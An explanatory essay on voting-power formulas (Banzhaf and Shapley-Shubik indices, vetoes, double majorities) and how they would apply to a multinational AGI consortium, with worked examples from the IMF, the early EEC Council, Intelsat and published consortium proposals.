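# Double-majority and square-root voting formulas for weighting states in an AGI consortium

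## Votes, quotas and voting power

When several states run an organisation together, its founding agreement has to settle how many votes each state gets and how many votes a decision needs. Most international organisations give every state one vote. Where members differ greatly in population, wealth or contribution, founders have often wanted something between equal votes and votes in proportion to size. Mathematicians and European governments have considered two such formulas for decades. Under the square-root rule, a state's voting power grows with the square root of its population, so a state with four times the population of another has about twice the power. Under a double majority, a proposal must pass two tests, usually support from a minimum share of the states and from states with a minimum share of the combined population.

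An AGI consortium would also need such a formula. It would be a joint project of several governments to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do practically all the intellectual work that people do. Governments might prefer a joint project to separate ones because it spreads the cost of chips and electricity and lowers the pressure to cut corners on safety in order to finish first. For a country with no prospect of building AGI itself, joining may be the only way to influence how others build it. But one member, in most proposals the United States, would start with far more AI capability than the rest. This leading state could carry on alone, so it has little reason to join a body whose other members can outvote it on everything. The others have little reason to pay for a body in which their votes never change a result. The United States has accepted one such bargain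 and refused another, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought that draws heavily on conversations with language models. It could have built a communications satellite system by itself in the 1960s, but gave up some control to the Intelsat consortium for the public-relations benefit of an international body. It stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted votes there.

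### Weight, quota and veto

A member's weight is its share of all votes, and the quota is the share a proposal needs to pass. A blocking minority is a group of members that can stop a proposal by opposing it. A single member that can do this alone has a veto.

Whether a member has a veto is a matter of subtraction. Suppose a member with weight *w* votes no and everyone else votes yes. The yes side then holds 100% − *w*, and the proposal fails if this is less than the quota *q*. So a member can block alone when its weight exceeds 100% minus the quota:

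$$w > 100\% - q$$

A state can pass a proposal alone only if its voting weight is at least the quota, *q*. With a quota of 65%, for example, a leading state needs 65% of the votes to pass a proposal alone but only slightly more than 35% to block one. With a share between those figures, it can block any proposal but needs other states' votes to pass one.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is the standard example of a single-member veto. Its 191 members decide ordinary matters by half of the weighted votes and some important ones by 85%, so a member with more than 15% can block the latter alone. The United States has 16.49% of the votes, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025). Japan comes next with 6.14%. (The IMF uses "quota" for a member's financial subscription and "voting power" for its weight, which differs from the usage here.)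 When the United States wanted to reduce its contribution, the members raised the quota for special decisions from 80% to 85% so that it could still block them with a smaller weight, according to *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions* (Leech and Leech, 2003).

The United States cannot pass anything alone. It needs the support of other members holding about a third of all votes for an ordinary decision, and more than two thirds for a special one. The high quota for special decisions also lets fairly small groups block them, such as Japan, Germany and France, which together hold 15.48% of the votes. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Keynes had made much the same point in the House of Lords in 1943, when he opposed the planned American veto and argued for simple majorities.

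In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, the economist Dennis Leech advises the United States to support simple majorities for all decisions if it wants more influence in the Fund. That is sound advice for a state that mostly wants to get proposals passed. A leading state in an AGI consortium might care far more about blocking one particular decision, such as an order to share its most advanced models, so a guaranteed veto may be worth losing much of its power to pass proposals.

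### Counting decisive positions

A member's weight is a poor guide to how often its vote matters. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* uses a well-known example in which members A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and the quota is 51. They can divide into yes and no in eight ways. The proposal fails in five of these, when nobody votes yes, when only one member does (three cases), or when only B and C do, which gives 50 votes. It passes in the other three. A member is decisive in a passing coalition if the proposal would fail without that member's votes.

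| Members voting yes | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A therefore has three decisive positions, B has one and C has one. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because B and C cannot pass anything without A, and A needs only one of them.

The Banzhaf index turns this count into a measure of voting power. Its absolute form is the number of a member's decisive positions divided by the number of coalitions that include the member, which is four here, so A scores 3/4 and B and C score 1/4 each. The more common normalised form divides by the total of everybody's decisive positions. If η (eta) is the number of decisive positions, member *i* has the index

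$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_n}$$

which gives 60%, 20% and 20%. Both forms treat all coalitions as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. The British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose worked out the idea in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf found it again in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work.

A member's voting power can differ greatly from its voting weight. With weights of 48%, 37% and 15% and a simple majority, any two members can win together, so all three have equal power, as Napel (2017) points out in *Voting Power*. In a two-party parliament, a party with 55% of the seats has all the power and its rival, with 45%, has none. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, call the first a "dictator" and the second a "dummy".

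Real treaties have created dummies by accident. From 1958 to 1972, the Council of the European Economic Community gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, with a quota of 12 out of 17. Luxembourg had no voting power, despite having a seemingly generous quarter of West Germany's votes. It could be decisive only if the other five members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. Belgium was decisive in 6 cases out of 32 and West Germany in 10, so Belgium had 60% of West Germany's power with half its votes.

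The quota matters as much as the weights. If the votes of A, B and C stay the same and the quota rises, the balance among them shifts twice. The last two columns of the table apply Coleman's distinction to A. Power to prevent is the share of passing divisions that A could have stopped by switching its vote, and power to initiate is the share of failing divisions that A could have rescued.

| Quota | Passing coalitions (of 8) | Decisive positions of A, B, C | A's power to prevent | A's power to initiate |
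|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 3, 1, 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 52 to 99 | 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 100% | 33% |
| 100 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 14% |

Raising the quota by one vote makes C a dummy and gives B a veto. A has a veto in every row, but its chance of getting a stalled proposal passed drops from 60% to 14%.

The same thing happens in the IMF on a larger scale. Petróczy calculates that the United States has a normalised Banzhaf index of 23.26%, well above its weight, when the quota is half the votes. When the quota is 85%, the United States, Japan, China and Germany each have an index of 2.90%. The United States can still block a proposal that every other member supports, and Japan cannot. Their indices are the same because the Banzhaf index treats members as if they voted by coin toss. The yes side would then reach 85% very rarely, and nearly all the coalitions that did would pass it so narrowly that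 losing Japan would defeat the proposal almost as surely as losing the United States. Judging a leading state's position therefore requires the veto test as well as the index.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003) warn in *A Priori Voting Power* that the normalised index is unreliable for comparing two rules, because it measures members' power relative to one another under a single rule. For example, three equal members each have a normalised index of one third under both majority rule and unanimity, but each is decisive half the time under majority rule and a quarter of the time under unanimity.

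The main alternative is the Shapley-Shubik index, which is based on members joining a coalition one at a time, with every possible order given equal weight. A member's power is the share of orders in which its arrival brings the total up to the quota. In the example with 50, 49 and 1 votes, A does this in four of the six orders and B and C in one each, so their shares are 67%, 17% and 17%.

Those numbers are close to Banzhaf's, but the two indices can differ widely when one large member faces many small ones. Petróczy takes a member with 20% of the votes, a simple majority, and 300 small members who share the rest equally. The large member's Banzhaf index is 99.89% and its Shapley-Shubik index is 24.92%. With only 50 small members, the figures are about 48% and 25%. Felsenthal and Machover attribute the difference to what each index is supposed to measure. They interpret Shapley-Shubik as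 a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide, and Banzhaf as influence over whether a proposal passes. An AGI consortium might have some revenue to divide, but decisions about when to train or release a system affect every member however it voted, so the Banzhaf index seems the better fit.

Neither index predicts what states will do. Members have allies, interests and diplomats, and they do not vote at random. Felsenthal and Machover accept this, but answer that the index measures only the part of a member's power that comes from the voting rule, which is the part a treaty can distribute. They compare it with equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful. This is a fair defence of using the index to compare rules. But counting coalitions does not measure the power a leading state has if it can credibly threaten to leave and build AGI alone, which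 matters a great deal when one member is far ahead.

### Two-tier voting

In a consortium of states, citizens choose governments, which then vote on the decisions, each casting all of its votes as a block. Theorists call this two-tier voting. Block voting makes a state's power differ from its voting weight. Leech and Leech explain that if a state with 50 votes sent 50 delegates who voted individually, its number of votes would be a good measure of its influence.

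Block voting also hides the minority within each country. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2012) gives a hypothetical example in which a majority in Malta supports a proposal, Italy splits into 30 million for and 29 million against, and all 43 million Spaniards oppose it. If each minister follows the national majority, Malta and Italy vote yes, and Italy's vote counts for all 59 million Italians. The proposal passes by a simple majority of the three countries' combined population, although some 72 million people oppose it and fewer than 31 million support it.

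A citizen's overall voting power in such a system is the chance of tipping the national result multiplied by the chance that the national vote tips the result in the council. The first chance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the country's population, which is the basis of Penrose's square-root rule. The calculation assumes that citizens make up their minds independently and that governments do what their majorities want. Życzkowski and Słomczyński call the second assumption idealistic, and it would be even more idealistic in a consortium with undemocratic members.

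### What a designer has to decide

A consortium must first decide how to measure each state's size. The IMF assesses its members' relative economic position with a formula that gives national income a weight of 50%, openness to the world economy 30%, economic variability 15% and reserves 5%. Intelsat used members' telephone traffic and later their use of its satellites. An AGI consortium could count money, computing power or people. This choice could determine much of the distribution of votes before a voting formula is chosen, since a state may lead in computing power but have a modest share of the members' population.

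Next the designer has to turn each member's size into votes. The obvious method is to make votes strictly proportional to size. The IMF departs from this slightly by dividing about 5% of all votes, called basic votes, equally among its members. A treaty can also cap the largest member's share or base votes on the square root of size.

A higher quota makes decisions harder to reach but reduces the risk that a majority will exploit the states it outvotes, a trade-off that Forethought's note takes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes. Even a small increase in the quota can make decisions much harder to reach. With a quota just over half, about half of all possible coalitions can pass a proposal, but Petróczy finds that in the IMF the share is 26% at a quota of 58%.

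A voting rule can add a second requirement. The Council of the Seabed Authority requires two thirds of its members and a majority in each of four chambers, which represent groups such as the largest investors in seabed mining. The European Union requires a share of states and a share of population. Napel notes that no single list of weights can reproduce the European rule. The veto test must then be applied to both requirements, because a member that cannot block a decision under one may be able to block it under the other.

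Finally, the agreement has to specify what happens if no majority forms. Intelsat's early rules let important decisions pass with the American votes plus 12.5% from other members, which meant some European support. For the budget, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the United States no longer needed the Europeans. In World Trade Organization disputes, a ruling takes effect unless the members agree by consensus to reject it. In an AGI consortium, the default outcome would determine what a veto can do. A leading state with a veto could stop the project if every large training run needed a vote, but could keep it going if runs continued until the members voted to halt them.

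## What published AGI consortium proposals say about votes

Researchers have published several plans for governments to build advanced AI together, but most don't specify a voting rule. The most detailed is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), in which the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project along the lines of Intelsat and drafts a treaty for it in plain English. He gives numbers for the votes, so readers can work out who would decide what. But he expects many of the details to be wrong, does not plan to take the work further, and has become more doubtful that such a project is desirable at all.

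### A majority of the votes for the United States

Nine countries would found MacAskill's project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive information in the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to semiconductor supply. Taiwan is too, but he leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. China and Taiwan could join later as ordinary members.

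Members would invest in the project and receive equity, meaning a share of its ownership and profits. Votes would follow equity, which MacAskill divides like this:

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

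A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or trained very large models without the project's permission. Half of the 10% would go to these countries in equal shares, and half in proportion to population. MacAskill probably means the 10% to be a share of the profits without votes. He lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members receive, and he limits the board of governors to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If votes followed equity instead, countries outside the project would vote on how to run it.

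The treaty would have to specify whether equity held by companies carries votes, because equity without votes raises everyone else's voting weight. If companies bought much of the 23% and had no votes, the United States would have 52% of the equity but a larger share of the votes. The split of the 15% among the other eight founders is also open. Equal shares would give each of them just under 2%. Shares in proportion to national income would leave New Zealand, a founder, far below the 1% of investment a country needs for a board seat.

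Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. MacAskill gives two reasons for this. The first is that the United States would have to agree to the project, and he thinks the most likely alternative is American dominance of AI anyway, through private companies or a national programme. The second is speed. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of the research that includes his note, describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. That should make the plan easier for the United States to accept and keep the project from getting stuck in bureaucracy.

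Measured by computing power, a 52% weight for the United States is modest and would be a good deal for the other founders. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts American AI computing capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined. If the G7 weighted votes by computing power, the United States would have 93% of them.

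Members would also promise to train models above 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval, and the project could change that threshold. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes neither approving a member's training run nor changing the threshold. Under the proposal as drafted, the United States could apparently let its own companies train large models outside the project and refuse everyone else the same permission. The other founders would have good reason to want both decisions on the list.

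MacAskill thinks other countries would join even so, because they would otherwise have almost no control over AGI. He suggests that they first form a coalition and negotiate with the United States together, since they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or sell to China. He admits that such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. This would work only if the coalition stayed united, and each member would be tempted to make a separate deal.

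Some rich countries have accepted small voting weights. The United Kingdom has about 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the Netherlands about 1%, according to Forethought's survey of international organisations. The survey tentatively concludes that weighted voting is feasible among Western allies. Most of the opposition to it has come from developing countries. The survey adds that states may accept weighted votes only in lending institutions, or only where members pay in a lot of money. An AGI consortium would probably meet the second condition, but its members would also have to give up developing AGI on their own, and a bank's shareholders make no comparable commitment.

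### Major decisions and the founders' test

For major decisions, MacAskill wants two thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. He mentions decisions about the model's basic values and rules, about deploying it, and about releasing its model weights. (These are the numbers that a model learns in training, and have nothing to do with voting weights. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.) The draft treaty has a longer list:

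- which company or companies will develop the AGI
- limits on the document that sets out how the AI should behave, such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person
- when to deploy a model
- whether to transfer intellectual property to private companies
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to exclude a country or company that is willing to invest and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
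- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

The members would also need a supermajority to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which ties safety measures to a model's capabilities.

The draft treaty leaves out the founders' test and requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. MacAskill does not explain the difference, which may well be an oversight, since he presents the draft as the same proposal in more detail. With the founders' test, the United States needs at least five other founders to agree to a major decision. Without it, the United States could win with the votes of countries that had bought equity later, even if all eight other founders objected.

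The founders' test is the main limit on American power in the voting rules, and limiting that power is one of the plan's central aims. MacAskill wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because that country's government could then become a world dictatorship. He thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would fear losing its power to the others and insist on checks. Also, few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so most of the governments in a coalition would probably resist one who did.

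Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives another reason why the rule for major decisions matters. If AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might gain such an advantage over everyone else that it became a de facto world government. Its board would presumably make the final decision on what the AI should do when its written instructions were unclear, so the board's voting rule would work as a constitution for the world. The argument assumes that progress is very fast and concentrated in one project, which Forethought considers possible but far from certain.

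A two-thirds quota restrains the United States in some of these decisions and protects it in others. A new model can't be used until the members vote to deploy it, so the other members can hold the United States back by voting no. But if the United States broke the agreement, enforcement would also need two thirds of the votes, and the United States could block it with its own 52%. The draft has no rule against a member voting on its own case. A treaty meant to restrain its largest member would need such a rule, or a different default outcome for enforcement.

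MacAskill would back up the votes with kill switches and encryption. In his main text, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them without the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Cryptographers can already divide a key this way with Shamir's secret sharing. This would enforce the founders' test even if a government ignored a vote. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse the kill switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The draft treaty contains none of these measures.

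The draft also describes its rules as temporary. The members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The draft does not specify what majority they would need, or what would happen if they missed the deadline. If the permanent arrangements required a treaty amendment, the United States could block any proposal that reduced its weight and carry on under the temporary rules. Two thirds is a fairly low quota for amendments. The World Health Organization uses it, but the World Trade Organization requires three quarters and the IMF 85%, according to Forethought's survey.

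*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggests a similar pair of tests. It describes an institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, whose members would be the countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Strategic decisions, such as changes to operations or to the policy on new members, could require a supermajority of the full members and another of the founders. The founders would negotiate the threshold.

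Petropoulos and colleagues have a different purpose for the founders' test, which is to let the founders protect the original mission as the institution grows. On the first day every full member would be a founder, so the two tests would count the same countries, and the founders' test would start to matter only when others joined. In MacAskill's project it would matter from the beginning, because one founder would have most of the votes.

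Both plans therefore contain a kind of double majority, but neither test depends on population. New Zealand and the United States would each be one founder among nine, and a country with a billion people that joined later would not count in the founders' test.

### Investment, population or shares

Petropoulos and colleagues also propose that a country's voting power could depend partly on its investment, with a weighted supermajority for major decisions. They do not specify what share of the votes investment should determine. A share of one tenth would produce something close to one country, one vote, while nine tenths would make the institution resemble the IMF. They also do not explain whether a strategic decision would have to pass the founders' test as well as the weighted vote.

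Each government would nominate one representative to the board, and a supermajority would have to approve each nominee. The board would appoint the executive director, admit members and approve decisions about building or releasing larger models, but would stay out of daily management. Countries with partial membership, which gives access only to less sensitive work, would have no vote, and companies could only advise. MacAskill would also deny companies a vote, to make the project more legitimate and easier for governments to accept. He would let them buy equity to raise more money and win over some of the private sector.

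It is hard to decide what should count as a member's investment. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their institution would need €30 to €35 billion in its first three years, and they expect much of it to come from the European Union's budget. If votes were allocated by investment, the EU would be one of the largest voters. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest only that the European Commission might have a seat with a tie-breaking vote, which would not help with major decisions because those require a supermajority. Countries that host data centres might also pay for their own infrastructure. The founders would have to decide whether that spending earned votes, and countries with room and electricity for data centres would want it to.

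Two texts from 2024, *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* and *Harnessing AI*, promote an international assembly that would write a treaty on AI. The first also promotes a joint public-private laboratory costing at least $15 billion. States would have votes in the assembly according to their population and gross domestic product (GDP). Both texts justify this weighting by citing the great differences in power between states and the three billion people who cannot read or have no internet access. They leave open the balance between population and GDP, which could greatly change a state's share of the votes. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its GDP, so its share in an assembly of all countries could be anywhere between the two.

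Forethought objects to weighting votes by population because, after AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, either with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. Under one person, one vote, the country that grew fastest could take over the project. Square-root weights would slow this down but not prevent it. Forethought therefore wants the treaty to fix each country's weight in advance.

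It also rejects one country, one vote, which would give New Zealand's 5 million people as much say as 340 million Americans and make the United States less willing to join. Forethought acknowledges that fixed, unequal weights could become very disproportionate later, even if they match population when the treaty is signed. A treaty could require periodic reviews, but every review would reopen the argument about whom to count.

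None of these proposals uses square-root weights. MacAskill's plan uses population most precisely, allocating 5% of the equity in strict proportion to it, but that equity may not carry votes. The square-root rule is meant to give citizens of different countries equal influence. These plans mostly do not address that aim and start instead from what the United States, or the largest funders, would accept.

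Another option is to let investors vote instead of states. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes an American company, "AGI Corp", whose shares people all over the world and sovereign wealth funds could buy. In one version, Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. If those were the only classes and a tenth of the shares were Class B, the Class B owners could outvote everyone else, with 100 votes to 90 for every 100 shares. A government could gain influence by buying shares, but its voting weight would depend on the class of its shares as much as on the amount it invested.

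### Plans without a formula

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 authors that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, do not propose a voting formula. Their plan is for what they call AI bridge powers, countries with strong research and some computing capacity, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The United States and China would not be members. The group wants "agile and streamlined" governance that avoids long searches for consensus. Member states would oversee appointed leaders, who would run the project independently. The plan leaves the details to the founding members.

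The proposals give more detail on how to share the benefits. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or researchers, and receive licences and access in proportion. This could make votes easier to agree on, because a large contributor that was sure of access to the models might accept fewer of them. The absence of the United States also makes agreement easier, because no member would have most of the computing power. But the wish for quick decisions does not determine which rule to adopt, because a simple majority of states and a rule that let the largest funder decide would both be quick. The same governments would probably not sign up to both.

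China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has a similar gap, since in June 2026 it was still undecided who would make its decisions. It is meant to widen access to AI, particularly in developing countries, not to build AGI. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen international AI bodies and agreements from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Chinese proposal scored 1. Any sovereign state could join, so its members would differ in size far more than MacAskill's nine founders do.

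### Why major states would want a blocking share

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes the most direct argument about what large states will accept. It proposes regulating AI chips by giving each one a security processor that makes the chip follow rules agreed between countries. The countries would need a way to approve updates to these rules as AI changed. In the basic design, a small group of major states or blocs would have to sign every update, which gives each of them a veto.

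Aarne and Petrie compare the system of required signatures with a vote in which an update needs a majority or supermajority, and some states may have more votes than others. They argue that any major state with too few votes to block an update alone would be in danger from the other states. Those states could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, or could force a leading developer to share its technology. No one has found a way to guarantee that rules will be neutral. Major states would therefore try to negotiate enough votes to block an update alone, and the vote would work much like the system of required signatures.

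The argument applies at least as strongly to an AGI consortium, where the other members would have an obvious motive to make the leading state hand over its technology. With a two-thirds quota, that state could block decisions with slightly more than a third of the votes, so it would not need 52% to protect itself. A state with few votes would have the same protection if the treaty required its consent to particular decisions.

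Aarne and Petrie also give the case against a blocking share. If the danger is that one state will gain too much power, it helps if a supermajority can overrule that state. States might agree to this if they were unsure which of them would be overruled. That uncertainty is plausible among countries of similar strength, but a state that already has most of the world's AI computing power can guess that it would be the one overruled.

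In a system of required signatures, each signatory has a veto, so the member most willing to take risks can block any new restriction. Adding more members with vetoes makes this problem worse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a single signature as a bloc, which would give them a stake without adding a veto for each.

When members deadlock, the default outcome matters more than the number of votes. Each update in Aarne and Petrie's design would expire after a period such as three months, so that nobody could keep running chips under old rules. If the members failed to agree on a replacement, the chips would lock, so any state with a veto could demand concessions by refusing to sign. Their solution is to let a majority extend the current rules while negotiations continue. In a group of three, however, two members could still refuse an extension to extract something from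 the third. Alternatively, expired chips could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules that allowed ordinary uses of AI but not frontier research. States might then be more willing to accept a vote without a veto, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

The strictest rule is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty would create a coalition to stop governments and companies from building superintelligence, so its aim is the opposite of an AGI consortium's. The coalition's executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could take new decisions only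 by consensus. Either member could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system. Other countries could join the council's discussions by invitation, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members. The draft keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

Consensus suits this treaty because a deadlock leaves the ban in place. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. If the two governments disagree, the training does not happen. A deadlock would, however, end an emergency change. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in response to a new danger, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval, so either government could end it by not approving it. In a consortium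 set up to build AGI, the same consensus rule would let either government threaten a halt to bargain over matters unrelated to safety.

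## Votes by contribution, with limits on the largest contributor

Most proposals for an AGI consortium start from the idea that larger contributors should get more votes, which gives members a reason to pay more. But one member may contribute so much that nobody else's vote matters. Earlier technology projects had the same problem, and their treaties limit the largest contributor in several ways.

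### Counting computing power

Computing power is an obvious measure of contribution, because training an AGI would take a great deal of it and members could provide it directly. It would give the United States 93% of the votes in a consortium of the G7, probably more than any other measure would. Abecassis and colleagues put China's capacity in October 2025 as equivalent to 231,000 H100 chips. If China joined the seven, the United States would still have 78% of the votes, China 17%, and the other six members less than 6% between them.

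New European data centres would not quickly change this. The European Union plans five AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that Abecassis and colleagues expect to have at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. If all 500,000 chips were in G7 countries and counted as H100s, and American capacity stopped growing, the United States would still have 65% of the votes. But American capacity is growing fast, since American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

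A treaty would also have to settle whether computing power counts toward the country where it is located or the country whose companies own it. Counting by location would let a country gain votes by hosting American companies' data centres, which would add to the American total if ownership decided. Other countries mostly need American chips to build their own capacity, so the United States could hold down their votes by restricting exports.

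Weighting votes by computing power also leaves out other things the project would need. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that the United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands for parts of the chip supply chain that nobody else can currently provide. The Netherlands would get almost no votes for ASML's contribution. Money is easier to count, and founders can negotiate how much each member pays, as in MacAskill's plan to sell the United States 52% of the equity.

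### Intelsat's first rules: a majority that needed partners

Intelsat is the closest precedent for a technology consortium with one dominant member. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 under an interim agreement. Each member's percentage set both its share of the costs and its votes. The founders estimated these percentages from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico gave the United States extra votes.

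The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States an original share of 61.0%. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%. Forethought gives 60.1% as the original share and 50.5% as the minimum, but these figures are inconsistent, because 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%.

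| Members | Votes at the start (%) | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The limit on newcomers thus protected the largest member. The governing committee tried to act unanimously. If that failed, it took ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. But a meeting was valid only if the members present together had at least 8.5 votes more than the largest member, so the United States could not meet alone.

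Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support. They included the type of satellite system, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges, the terms for new members and the committee's own rules of procedure. To pass, these decisions needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, which meant 73.5 votes at the start. Opponents therefore needed more than 26.5 votes to block a decision that the United States wanted. The European founders had 30.5, which was enough if they voted together but not if Britain (8.4 votes), France or West Germany (6.1 each) sided with the United States. Britain had insisted that the Europeans should be free to vote separately, according to Forethought's survey of international organisations.

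For four of the fourteen matters (the type of satellite system, a budget category, a contract and a launch), the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes if the committee had not decided within 60 days. A decision then needed 69.5 votes, and opponents needed more than 30.5 to stop it. The Europeans had exactly 30.5, so the United States could go ahead with only Canada, Australia and Japan. The lower margin applied only to the first satellites and to basic global coverage, which the treaty aimed to achieve in 1967. Later improvements always needed the full 12.5.

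The largest member also had a veto on all fourteen matters, and would have kept it even with less than half the votes. If its weight is *w*, the quota is *w* + 12.5, and the others can reach this without it only if their combined 100 − *w* is at least that large. So the largest member has a veto whenever

$$100 - w < w + 12.5, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 43.75$$

As Intelsat grew, the margin protected the Europeans less. Once newcomers had about 4.4% of the votes, they, Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply the 12.5% the United States needed, without any European support. At the full 17%, the newcomers' votes alone would have been enough. An AGI consortium that expected to grow could avoid this by requiring the support of some of the founders, as MacAskill proposes.

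Members could also lose votes by refusing to pay more. No Intelsat member had to contribute more than its share of the $200 million cost estimated in the treaty, but others could cover its part of any extra cost and receive a larger percentage. This could matter much more in an AGI consortium. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware and electricity for a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. If votes followed payments that grew this fast, the richest member could gain a larger majority by continuing to pay.

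The voting rules also understate American control of early Intelsat. Comsat, a private company that the American government had set up for the purpose, cast the American votes and managed the satellite system. It could choose contractors for contracts of up to $500,000 without the committee's approval. According to Forethought, however, the members rarely used the voting rules and made most decisions unanimously.

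### The promise to renegotiate

The European governments accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Forethought reports that all sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position later. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to give up some influence afterwards.

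The treaty set a timetable for keeping the promise. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of receiving the report. The permanent rules had to protect members' investments and let all members contribute to general policy, but the treaty did not specify how many votes each would have. The target date for the new rules was 1 January 1970, but the old ones stayed in force until the members replaced them, so delay suited the United States. American negotiators had tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) came into force on 12 February 1973, three years late.

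The United States nevertheless gave up its majority, so the promise had some value. An AGI consortium might not be able to wait three years, so a safer version would specify what happens if members miss the deadline. For example, the leading state's votes could fall automatically to an agreed share until members adopted new rules.

### Intelsat from 1973: a cap and an override

The new agreement limited each governor on Intelsat's board to 40% of the votes. The board had about 20 governors, each representing a large member or a group of small ones, and their votes depended on how much their countries used the satellites. The other governors received equal shares of any votes above the cap, according to JAXA's *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the voting rules.

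Dividing the excess votes equally helps small members most, proportionally. Suppose one governor was entitled to 52% of the votes and there were 19 others. The cap would remove 12 percentage points from that governor, and each of the others would receive about 0.63. A governor with 1.5% would then have 42% more votes, while one with 10% would have 6% more.

If the governors could not agree unanimously, a decision of substance could pass in either of two ways:

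- at least four governors voted for it, with at least two thirds of the votes
- all the governors but three voted for it, however many votes they had

With 40% of the votes, the United States needed at least three partners who together held another 26.7% to pass a decision. The other governors held only 60% of the votes, less than the two-thirds quota, but the United States still could not block a decision alone, because 17 of the 20 governors could overrule it. It needed three other governors on its side. The European Union's four-member clause works in much the same way.

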